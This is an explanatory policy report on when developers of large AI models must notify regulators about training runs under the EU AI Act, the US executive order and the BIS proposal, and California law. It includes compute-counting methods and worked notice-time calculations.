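# Reporting AI training runs at planning, at threshold crossing or after completion

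## How a training run unfolds and who knows about it

A few companies train AI models on such a large scale that governments have started to require reports about the work, or to propose requiring them. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), from the start of that computation to the final version. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the single additions or multiplications that the chips perform. Regulators add these up over every stage of training that their rule includes, and the total is the model's cumulative training compute. The developer must report if this total exceeds a set level, called the reporting threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts the threshold at 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President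 Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, put it at 10^26.

The threshold determines which runs developers must report, but not when they must report them. A planning report is due when a developer intends or expects to train a model above the threshold, a crossing report when cumulative training compute passes the threshold, and a completion report when the run has ended or the developer is about to use or release the model. The practical difference is notice time, the time between when the regulator receives the report and when the run ends. A planning report can give months of notice time, while a completion report gives none.

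Without such a duty, officials find out about training runs late. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that until the 2023 order, only the companies knew the specifics of their largest runs, and the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did.

### From budget to release

Before a large run, the developer decides roughly how big the model will be, how much data it will process, and how many chips that takes and for how long, then reserves the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that mistakes at this stage are expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to estimate the compute well. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) expects developers to estimate the total before the main run starts, since they allocate computing resources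 up front.

Most developers rent at least some of their chips from a compute provider, which is a cloud or data-center company. The provider can even be a rival. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceXAI owns. When a customer reserves chips, the provider knows who is paying, which chips the customer wants and for how long, but not what they will be used for unless the customer explains. If a developer uses its own data center, no outside provider has even this information. Officials can work out from public information which companies have enough chips for a very large run, but not whether a company is planning one.

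The developer next trains small, cheap trial models to compare designs and data, and uses the results to forecast how the large one will perform. These forecasts rely on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute grows. The developer therefore often has an idea of the model's likely abilities, as well as its size, before the main run starts. Trial work can account for most of a project's cost. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built on top of an openly available one. It reports that the final run cost under $450,000 and total development about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. Under the EU guidelines, a developer may leave out experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them.

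Pre-training, the central stage, comes next and can take weeks or months. The model processes a very large amount of text and other data in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the model's weights after each batch. The developer watches the error fall and saves intermediate versions that it can test. The provider normally cannot see the code or the data, but it can see chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. It could probably recognise large-scale training from these, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The government does not see any of this unless somebody reports it.

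After pre-training, the developer refines the model. It may continue training on selected material (mid-training), fine-tune on worked examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training process strengthens whatever produced the good ones. How much compute these later stages take now matters for reporting rules. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and recommended that regulators count pre-training alone. That looks dated. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed compute budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to about 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters (individual weights). These models are tiny, so the percentages can't be applied directly to the largest ones, but the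 upward trend makes it harder to treat the later stages as negligible.

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for safety testing and for training auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers. The developer has to make these distinctions, because a compute provider can't make them from chip-hours alone.

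Once the model works, the developer's staff can start using it, sometimes in an intermediate version while training continues. To the provider, the workload now looks more like inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers. Governments can easily miss this period. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

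Everybody else learns that the model exists when it is released, but not necessarily how the developer made it. The disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) suggest that a full account would include the compute behind the final run, the type and number of chips, and the name of the provider. A developer earns credit on the hardware criterion only if it gives the chips used for the model in question, rather than those it generally uses. Even a government that receives all this has to take it largely on trust. None of the three jurisdictions compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers submit.

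### Two ways to count the operations

The European Commission describes two methods and lets developers choose, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

One starts from the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the network. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, needs about four. One of the guidelines' examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

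Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so the sensible figure for P is the number of parameters active per token, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reinforcement learning also needs an adjustment, because the model has to generate its answers before learning from them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts six operations per parameter for an ordinary training token and eight for a token that the model generated during reinforcement learning.

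The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieves. If the cluster mixes types of chip, H is a weighted average. Mixed clusters are fairly common. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, for example, describes a Meta cluster in Ohio that joins several generations of Nvidia hardware in one network.

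The first method needs the model's size and the amount of data, which the developer knows and the provider normally does not. The hardware method is better suited to an outsider, but its least reliable input is U. The guidelines' worked examples use 50% for U. The Beam developers measured 21% in steady pre-training and an average of 18% including the slow periods after restarts. An outsider who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed 50% for a run like that would overstate its compute by a factor of more than two.

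### An illustrative run

Take 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 40% utilisation. In one day they perform

50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

The run passes 10^25 operations on about day 6 and 10^26 on about day 58. It finishes on about day 88, after 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The model-based formula gives the same total for a dense model with one trillion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens. The provider's bill would show about 105 million chip-hours, which comes to roughly $190 million at $1.80 an hour, a rate that Heim and Koessler used in 2024 and called rather optimistic.

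If the developer files each report as soon as it is due, a planning report gives the regulator at least 88 days of notice. A crossing report gives about 82 days if the threshold is 10^25, with most of the run still ahead, but about 30 days if it is 10^26, with only the last third left.

These dates move with utilisation:

| Average utilisation | Operations per day | Passes 10^25 | Passes 10^26 | Reaches 1.5 × 10^26 |
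|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 9.0 × 10^23 | day 11 | day 111 | day 167 |
| 40% | 1.7 × 10^24 | day 6 | day 58 | day 88 |
| 50% | 2.1 × 10^24 | day 5 | day 47 | day 70 |

A forecast made before day 1 is uncertain. With the 30% margin that the EU allows, an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could mean anything from 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^26, which at 40% utilisation puts the end date between day 61 and day 114. A developer that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, may end up above it at 1.04 × 10^25. The European Commission therefore tells developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use during training.

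If reinforcement learning takes between 20% and 28% of the total and runs at the same utilisation as pre-training (a generous assumption), pre-training ends between day 63 and day 70. A report triggered by crossing 10^26 on day 58 would therefore arrive when pre-training, the longest stage, is nearly over.

The illustrative run uses deliberately simple hardware that is small by the standards of late 2026. In August 2024 the largest site had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. In October 2026 it raised its estimate for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, to the equivalent of 764,000 H100s (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). If that whole site trained one model at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^25 operations in about nine hours and 10^26 during the fourth day, and would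 complete the illustrative run in under six days. This is an extreme case, since companies also use such sites for experiments and for serving customers, and they have tended to use extra capacity for bigger runs. Still, a fixed threshold can give much less notice on a new cluster than on an old one.

### Why the rules count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but the main reason to count operations instead is timing. A developer can estimate compute before training and measure it during training. Capability tests require a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until the model is in use. Heim and Koessler conclude that a first filter has to rest on something that is easy to measure early, which at present rules out both capability tests and user counts. Reports made at planning or at threshold crossing depend on this early measurement,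 while a completion report could in principle use some other trigger.

They give three further reasons. Compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same algorithm gets a weaker model. Compute providers can check how much a developer uses without learning how the model works. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms.

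The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk only indirectly. More compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability, which tends to go with greater risk. Each link is loose, and the last depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can cope with misuse. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Better algorithms loosen the connection further by achieving the same capability with less compute, and some powerful models never reach the threshold. Other researchers, notably Hooker in 2024, have questioned the proxy itself and warned that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete.

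How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If a compute figure alone decided whether a company could release a model, the errors in both directions would be hard to defend. A duty to notify is a much smaller burden when it falls on the wrong model, and the regulator can follow up with questions and tests. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds in roughly this way, to identify models for closer scrutiny, and basing the choice of safety measures on better evidence. Omissions remain a problem, because a dangerous model below the threshold produces no report for the regulator to follow up.

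## Reports due when a run is planned

A planning report can give a government more notice than any other kind, but the duty to file one depends on what a company intends. An intention is harder to date than a threshold crossing or a finished run, which leave traces on a cluster, because a plan takes shape over months and people inside the company may disagree about whether it is settled. Legislators who want planning reports therefore have to define when a company counts as intending to train a model above the threshold.

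### What counts as intent

Before a large training run, a company usually sets a budget, reserves chips, signs a contract and estimates the compute it will need. Any of these steps could trigger the reporting requirement.

Budgets tend to be set first, and a board may approve spending on next year's main model before the engineers have settled its design. A report at that point would contain almost no information about the run, since the same money pays for staff, data, experiments and serving customers, and boards sometimes cut budgets after approving them. In the Thomson Reuters project, the final run accounted for only about 1% of the total cost, so an official who saw the budget would have learned very little about the size of the run.

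A chip reservation specifies the number of chips and the dates, but not the size of any one run. Suppose a developer reserves the 50,000 H100s of the illustrative run for 90 days, enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the developer uses all of these operations to train one model, the run is above the American threshold. If it splits them evenly between two models, each run uses about 7.7 × 10^25, which is reportable in the EU but not in the United States. The developer may also decide to use the chips to serve customers instead.

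A signed contract shows more commitment because the developer would normally have to pay to get out of it. The compute provider also holds a copy. But a contract for cloud capacity can last for years and let the customer run whatever it likes, and a developer with its own data centers may sign no contract for a particular run. A reporting duty tied to contracts would cover companies that rent compute but miss those that own it, including some of the largest.

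Of these records, only the compute estimate is in the same unit as the threshold. It also comes latest, because a developer can't make a good estimate until it has used trial models to settle the model's size and the amount of data. The developer alone decides when to write the estimate down. If the duty to report begins only when the developer knows the total, it has an incentive to delay the calculation.

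### The American design

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies "developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order used this term for broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it is trained, so in practice whether a planned run had to be reported depended on the threshold of 10^26 operations.

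The order required companies to report their ongoing and planned training and its security, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. A company that had only planned a run would have had little to report beyond the first item.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from industry to prepare for national defence, and this shaped the purpose of the reports. According to the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models or planned to, whether it should stimulate development, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers. In announcing the proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which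 administers export controls, stressed safety, resistance to cyberattack and the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. A rough plan is useful for a survey of industrial capacity even if it later changes, but officials who want to examine a particular run before it starts need a firmer one.

The bureau began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies would start sending the government their safety test results. The bureau sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to, so no company had to decide on its own whether its plans were firm enough to count. However, a company the bureau had not heard of would not have received the survey.

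In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace this single survey with a standing duty, under which companies would have to come forward themselves. The process had four steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails the bureau if it is conducting a run above 10^26 operations or plans to conduct one within six months. A notice due on 15 April covers everything planned until 15 October. The rule's preamble adds activities that took place during the quarter just ended.
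2. The bureau sends questions on the topics in the executive order, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them once the bureau points this out. It has seven days to answer any further questions that the bureau asks to clarify the answers, and it can request an extension.
4. If the company then has nothing more to report, it has to confirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates. After that it can stay silent until it has a new run to declare.

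A company that gave notice on 15 April 2025 and then dropped its plans would have sent its last confirmation on 15 January 2027. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time.

The proposal defined neither "plan" nor "intent", so a company could argue that it had no plan until its board or chief executive had approved one. The proposal also dropped the order's word "demonstrating", which at least suggested some outward evidence, such as a purchase of chips. It did define "knowledge", by reference to the export-control regulations. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the term in those regulations includes awareness that an event is highly probable. But the reporting duty did not use the term. If it had, a company that thought a run above 10^26 highly probable would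 have had to report it even before the final decision.

The duty also left unclear whether separate stages of training counted as one run. It covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and a training run meant any process by which a model learns from data. A developer planning 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could have called these two runs, both below the threshold, although the model would receive 1.1 × 10^26 in total. The EU counts a model's training compute cumulatively, which rules out this reading.

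President Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 immediately halted its implementation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, recorded the rule as still a proposal in late 2024. The Commerce Department's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed it at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), though the entry may be a leftover. The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule since, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal. The export rule from November 2026 that Jones Day describes removed a different Biden-era measure,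 the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing of advanced chips.

The bureau drew its power to survey industry from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. Revoking Order 14110 removed the instruction to use that power on AI developers, but not the power itself. For now the federal approach is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary government review of frontier models, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, and an accord that six companies signed in September. The review takes place before public release, so it doesn't depend on the government knowing about a run at the planning stage.

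### The European design

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer must therefore report a run at the planning stage if it is already known that the model will meet the condition. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, and marks no change to this article.

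The article does not specify who has to know, or how certain they must be. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate their computing resources up front, so they can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, anticipate what is coming to market, and lets the developer start talking to the office. The recital describes this as especially important for models that a developer plans to release openly, because safeguards are harder to apply once anyone can download the weights.

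The recital refers only to knowing before training is *completed*, which could mean halfway through the run. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to make the estimate earlier, before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week notification period has begun. The Commission also expects notice when a developer can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. This largely removes the advantage of not making an estimate, since a developer with 50,000 chips reserved for three months could hardly claim that it did not foresee reaching 10^25.

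That reading is the European Commission's. Its *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could argue that "known" means more than "reasonably likely". But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and most developers would probably rather send a short notice than go to court over it.

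The notice is short. The guidelines ask for the estimated compute to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25, for example) and a description of how the developer arrived at it. They do not ask for a start date, the location of the cluster or the intended use of the model. A developer trying to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk should also include achieved or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as architecture, number of parameters and expected tool use. So the Commission is most likely to see a capability forecast at the planning stage when a developer wants to avoid the classification. Planned safeguards do not count as an argument, and the developer's other obligations continue while the Commission considers the case.

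If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and, since 2 August 2026, can also fine the developer. The obligations began a year earlier, and the guidelines' instructions for that date are the clearest evidence that the Commission means to cover plans. The Commission expected notice within two weeks from any developer that on 2 August 2025 had trained, was training or was *planning* to train a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market" after that date.

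The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. At the planning stage, the duty to report therefore depends on whether the developer intends both to train above 10^25 and to supply the model in the EU. A developer that has decided on the run but not on an EU release could argue that it can wait to report. However, the FAQ counts a model as placed on the market even when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

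Nothing public shows how well the duty works. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the address of an AI Office mailbox for these notifications and mentions practical guidance on making them, but the Commission's FAQ gives no count of notices received. Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but not the dates of the notices, so even a complete list would not show whether developers had given notice before training, during it or just before release.

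### How much notice each design gives

Suppose the illustrative 88-day run starts on 1 May and ends on 27 July. For the table, also suppose that the developer files on the last permitted day.

| Design | When the developer settles on the run | Report due | Notice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | by 15 January | 15 January | 193 days |
| US proposal | 16 January to 15 April | 15 April | 103 days |
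| US proposal | 16 to 30 April | 15 July | 12 days |
| EU Article 52 | 1 March | 15 March | 134 days |
| EU Article 52 | 30 April | 14 May | 74 days |

The bureau chose fixed quarterly dates partly because they make the American schedule easy to follow. But a decision taken on 16 April instead of 15 April gives the government 91 fewer days of notice, and the report then arrives after the run has passed 10^26 operations, around 27 June. In the last European case, the run passes 10^25 on about 6 May, eight days before the notice has to arrive. Even when developers must report planned runs, then, the report can arrive after the run has crossed the threshold. Article 52's fixed limit does not prevent this, though its "without delay" requirement should when a developer acts in good faith.

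Faster clusters make the gap worse. On a cluster the size of Stargate Abilene, Europe's two-week reporting deadline and the 30 days the American rule allows for answering questions could both last longer than the training. Almost all of the notice would then have to come before training starts, so the rule would have to apply from when the developer reserves chips or makes its first serious estimate.

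The executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the bureau planned to handle in a separate survey. The illustrative cluster would finish a run of that size in under an hour and a half, so a crossing report could not give useful notice of it, but a planning report might.

### Objections and replies

An official who receives a forecast of 1.5 × 10^26 operations cannot measure it, because the run has not started. A company that reports no plans may or may not be telling the truth. The official can, however, compare the forecast with the training records later. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, and a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to explain why. This deters careless or dishonest forecasts, but it does little about an unreported run that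 is already under way.

The American proposal would also have required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, including clusters they only planned to acquire. At the speed used for the illustrative run, that is about 101,000 H100s. Officials could have asked the owner of such a cluster why it had declared no run. This check would have left a large gap, though, because the illustrative run crosses the 10^26 threshold on a cluster half that size.

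The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended another source of information, a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report to the bureau. This may be the most useful check on plans, because the engineers who reserve the chips and size the model know about a run long before it leaves any trace outside the company.

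Developers can also plan to stay just under the threshold of 10^25. This is harmless if they really do stop at 9.9 × 10^24, because they have only trained a slightly smaller model. A low forecast followed by a larger run is a harder problem, and it can easily happen innocently because the EU guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. The Commission expects developers below the threshold to monitor compute throughout the model's life and to notify it as soon as they see that the total will pass 10^25. Legislators could go further and require planning reports for estimates of 7.7 × 10^24 or more, the lowest figure that a 30% overrun would carry past the threshold. Developers would then also have to file a short notice for some models that never reach it.

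A developer may also change a run after reporting it, extending training because the results are good or stopping early because they are poor. A duty to update the report would address this, and the American proposal had a stronger one than the EU guidelines. It would have required a company with a reportable run to report any additions or changes every quarter, though a change on 16 April could have waited until 15 July. The EU guidelines explicitly require a second notification only from a developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and only if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Their section on notification contains no general duty to correct the figure when a forecast of 2 × 10^25 becomes a run of 6 × 10^25. Developers must keep technical documentation up to date, including on computing resources, so the Commission can find out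 by asking, but it first needs a reason to ask. A sensible rule would require a new notice within days whenever the expected total, the start date or the end date moves by more than a stated amount.

Some planned runs will never happen, so a notice works better as a forecast that the developer can withdraw without penalty. If officials treated it as a promise, abandoned plans would be a nuisance for both sides, and companies would learn to wait until they were certain before reporting. The American proposal partly allowed for withdrawal through its seven quarterly confirmations, in which companies would have told the bureau that a declared run was no longer planned. With at most 15 companies reporting, the bureau could have handled a fair number of notices for runs that never took place.

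Secrecy is a more serious worry for developers. A planning report describes a product that competitors do not yet know about, and the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act already prohibits publication unless the President finds that withholding the information would harm national defence. The EU approach reduces the risk by collecting only a compute figure and a method, which reveal far less than a full account of the company's plans and security measures. But an official who has only those two items can do little with the extra weeks except ask for more information.

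## Reports due when compute passes the threshold

A crossing report depends on a running total of the model's training compute. The reporting period starts when the total passes the threshold, and nobody has to establish what the company intended. Article 52 of the AI Act includes both this trigger and the one for plans, each with a two-week limit.

A developer that forecast its run correctly should already have sent a notice, so this half of the article matters mainly when a developer crosses the threshold unexpectedly. Suppose a developer with 5,000 H100s, a tenth of the illustrative cluster, plans to stop at 8 × 10^24 operations on about day 47. Because the model is still improving, the developer continues training, passes 10^25 halfway through day 59 and stops at 1.1 × 10^25 on day 65. If it decided on day 47 to go that far, it knew then that it would cross the threshold, and its two-week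 deadline fell on day 61. If it extended the run a few days at a time, it could argue that it knew only when the total passed the threshold. Its notice could then arrive about eight days after training ended.

From the moment a model passes the threshold, the European Commission also holds its developer to the duties for models with systemic risk, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and protecting it against theft. The date of crossing therefore matters even to a developer that gave notice months earlier. According to the law firm Steptoe, the maximum fine for breaching the obligations on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

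### What goes into the total

Under the general rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the Commission may have reissued them, but the law firm describes no change to which compute counts.

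Reinforcement learning clearly counts toward the compute total, since it updates the model's weights. But the guidelines' annex on counting does not mention it by name, so developers have to work out how to treat the answers the model generates during training. Suppose a developer generates ten answers of equal length and trains on one of them. At two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, the developer spends 26 operations per parameter for each token it keeps, compared with six if it counts only the training step. Discarded samples count under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, which suggests that 26 is the right figure.

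This choice can determine whether a run crosses the threshold. If the developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 2.6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning of this kind, the full count passes 10^26 about six days into the reinforcement learning stage on the illustrative cluster. The narrow count reaches only 9.6 × 10^25 by the end of the run.

The total excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it generated. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger parent model, can leave even more compute uncounted. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a developer could train a parent with 10^26 operations and a smaller model with 5 × 10^24, and the smaller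 model would remain below the EU threshold. The parent would need its own notice if the developer also placed it on the EU market.

It is less clear whether discarded work counts. When a large run goes wrong, the developer may return to a saved version and repeat several days of training. The lost operations contributed nothing to the final weights, which suggests leaving them out. But a developer that multiplies chips by total time will include the lost days unless it subtracts them, while one that multiplies parameters by the tokens behind the final version will not. Five lost days on the illustrative cluster come to 8.5 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of the run and well within the 30% margin of error. If the developer abandons a run, its compute doesn't count as long as only the staff's experience carries over. If the next run starts from the abandoned weights, the compute behind them counts.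 When a developer merges the weights of several models, the compute behind each model's weights also counts.

The developer's own fine-tuning also counts, even after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of one model's lifecycle. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 operations that receives 10^23 more in each monthly update would pass the threshold with the sixth update, after about half a year of public use. A developer could dispute counting training done after release, because the Act's preamble refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment".

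It is also unclear how to count compute for several variants of one base model. If a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations and makes three specialised versions with 10^24 each, the total is 9 × 10^24 for each version but 1.1 × 10^25 for the whole family. The Commission's broad idea of a model supports using the larger figure, while its general rule supports the smaller, since compute spent on one variant does not contribute to the others.

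Hardware measurements need two corrections. First, training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, and the Commission doesn't count this recomputation. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so their raw count is a third too high. Second, the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit but uses the chip's 16-bit peak speed in the formula could report about half the true total.

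### American definitions

American definitions are much shorter. Executive Order 14110 counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but did not list the stages to include.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. This closes the gap between training stages left by the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, but the definition does not mention synthetic data or discarded runs. The law does not require a report when training compute crosses the threshold.

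Heim and Koessler had three reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning took little compute when they wrote, and the research linking compute to performance rests mostly on pre-training compute. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring its compute. The growth of reinforcement learning has not changed this last reason.

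Counting only pre-training compute would often leave the crossing date unchanged. If reinforcement learning uses a quarter of the illustrative run's compute, pre-training reaches 1.125 × 10^26 operations and passes 10^26 on the same day under either count. The dates differ for models whose pre-training ends just below the threshold, which would cross it during later training under the EU's method and never under Heim and Koessler's.

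### Changes to another developer's model

The European Commission regards a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original counts as a model with systemic risk, the modified model does too, and its new provider must send its own notice.

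For an original model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a third is 5 × 10^25, which the illustrative cluster would take 29 days to perform. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the same cluster passes on its second day. Lacking this information can therefore subject a company to a much stricter limit. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might reach the one-third level at the time and called the criterion mainly forward-looking.

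The one-third rule can also mean that no one has to report a crossing. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first developer never passed the threshold, and the second does not become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither has to notify the Commission. If the second developer added 3 × 10^24 instead, it would become the model's provider. It would then have to report, because the compute used to train the reused weights counts toward the total, which would be 1.1 × 10^25.

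### How the count moves the date

The illustrative run uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 87.8 days. The table applies a 10^26 threshold to it under four counts. Each row below the first adds one item to the run's own operations.

| What the developer counts | Crossing | Time left in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run's own operations | after 58.5 days | 29.3 days |
| Also 2 × 10^25 for private synthetic data made beforehand | after 46.8 days | 41.0 days |
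| Also 4 × 10^25 behind weights reused from an earlier model | after 35.1 days | 52.7 days |
| Also a full recomputation of the forward pass | after 43.9 days | 43.9 days |

The EU's method counts the synthetic data and the reused weights but not the recomputation. California's definition probably leaves out the synthetic data, since generating data is not training. With the same threshold, the same run could therefore cross nearly 12 days later under California's definition than under the EU's method. A broader count gives the regulator more notice because work done before pre-training counts toward the threshold.

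### Calculating notice time

Let D be the length of the run, C its final compute, T the threshold and d the delay between the crossing and the report. Assume that the cluster works at a constant rate and that the total starts at zero. It then performs C/D operations a day and reaches the threshold after D × T/C days. The rest of the run lasts D × (1 − T/C) days, and the delay takes up part of that:

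notice time = D × (1 − T/C) − d

For the illustrative run and a threshold of 10^26, this gives 87.8 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 29 days, if the developer reports at once. A two-week delay leaves about 15 days. A negative result means the report arrives after the run has ended.

| Chips | Final compute | Threshold | Run lasts | Notice, no delay | Notice, two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 87.8 days | 81.9 days | 67.9 days |
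| 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 87.8 days | 29.3 days | 15.3 days |
| 50,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 64.4 days | 5.9 days | −8.1 days |
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 8.8 days | 8.2 days | −5.8 days |
| 500,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 8.8 days | 2.9 days | −11.1 days |

If the developer stops at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the report can arrive about eight days after training ends. With ten times the chips, the original run would take less than nine days, so a two-week deadline can't guarantee a report before training ends, however low the threshold.

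The formula can also be written in terms of the cluster's daily output, R = C/D:

notice time = (C − T)/R − d

The regulator gets notice before a run ends only if the run exceeds the threshold by more than the cluster can compute during the reporting delay. The illustrative cluster performs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in two weeks, so with a threshold of 10^26, a run would have to exceed 1.24 × 10^26 operations to be reported before it ended. A cluster the size of Stargate Abilene would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations in the same time. If Article 52 covered only thresholds already met, a developer using that whole site could train a model with more than 30 times the compute of the EU threshold and finish before its notice was due.

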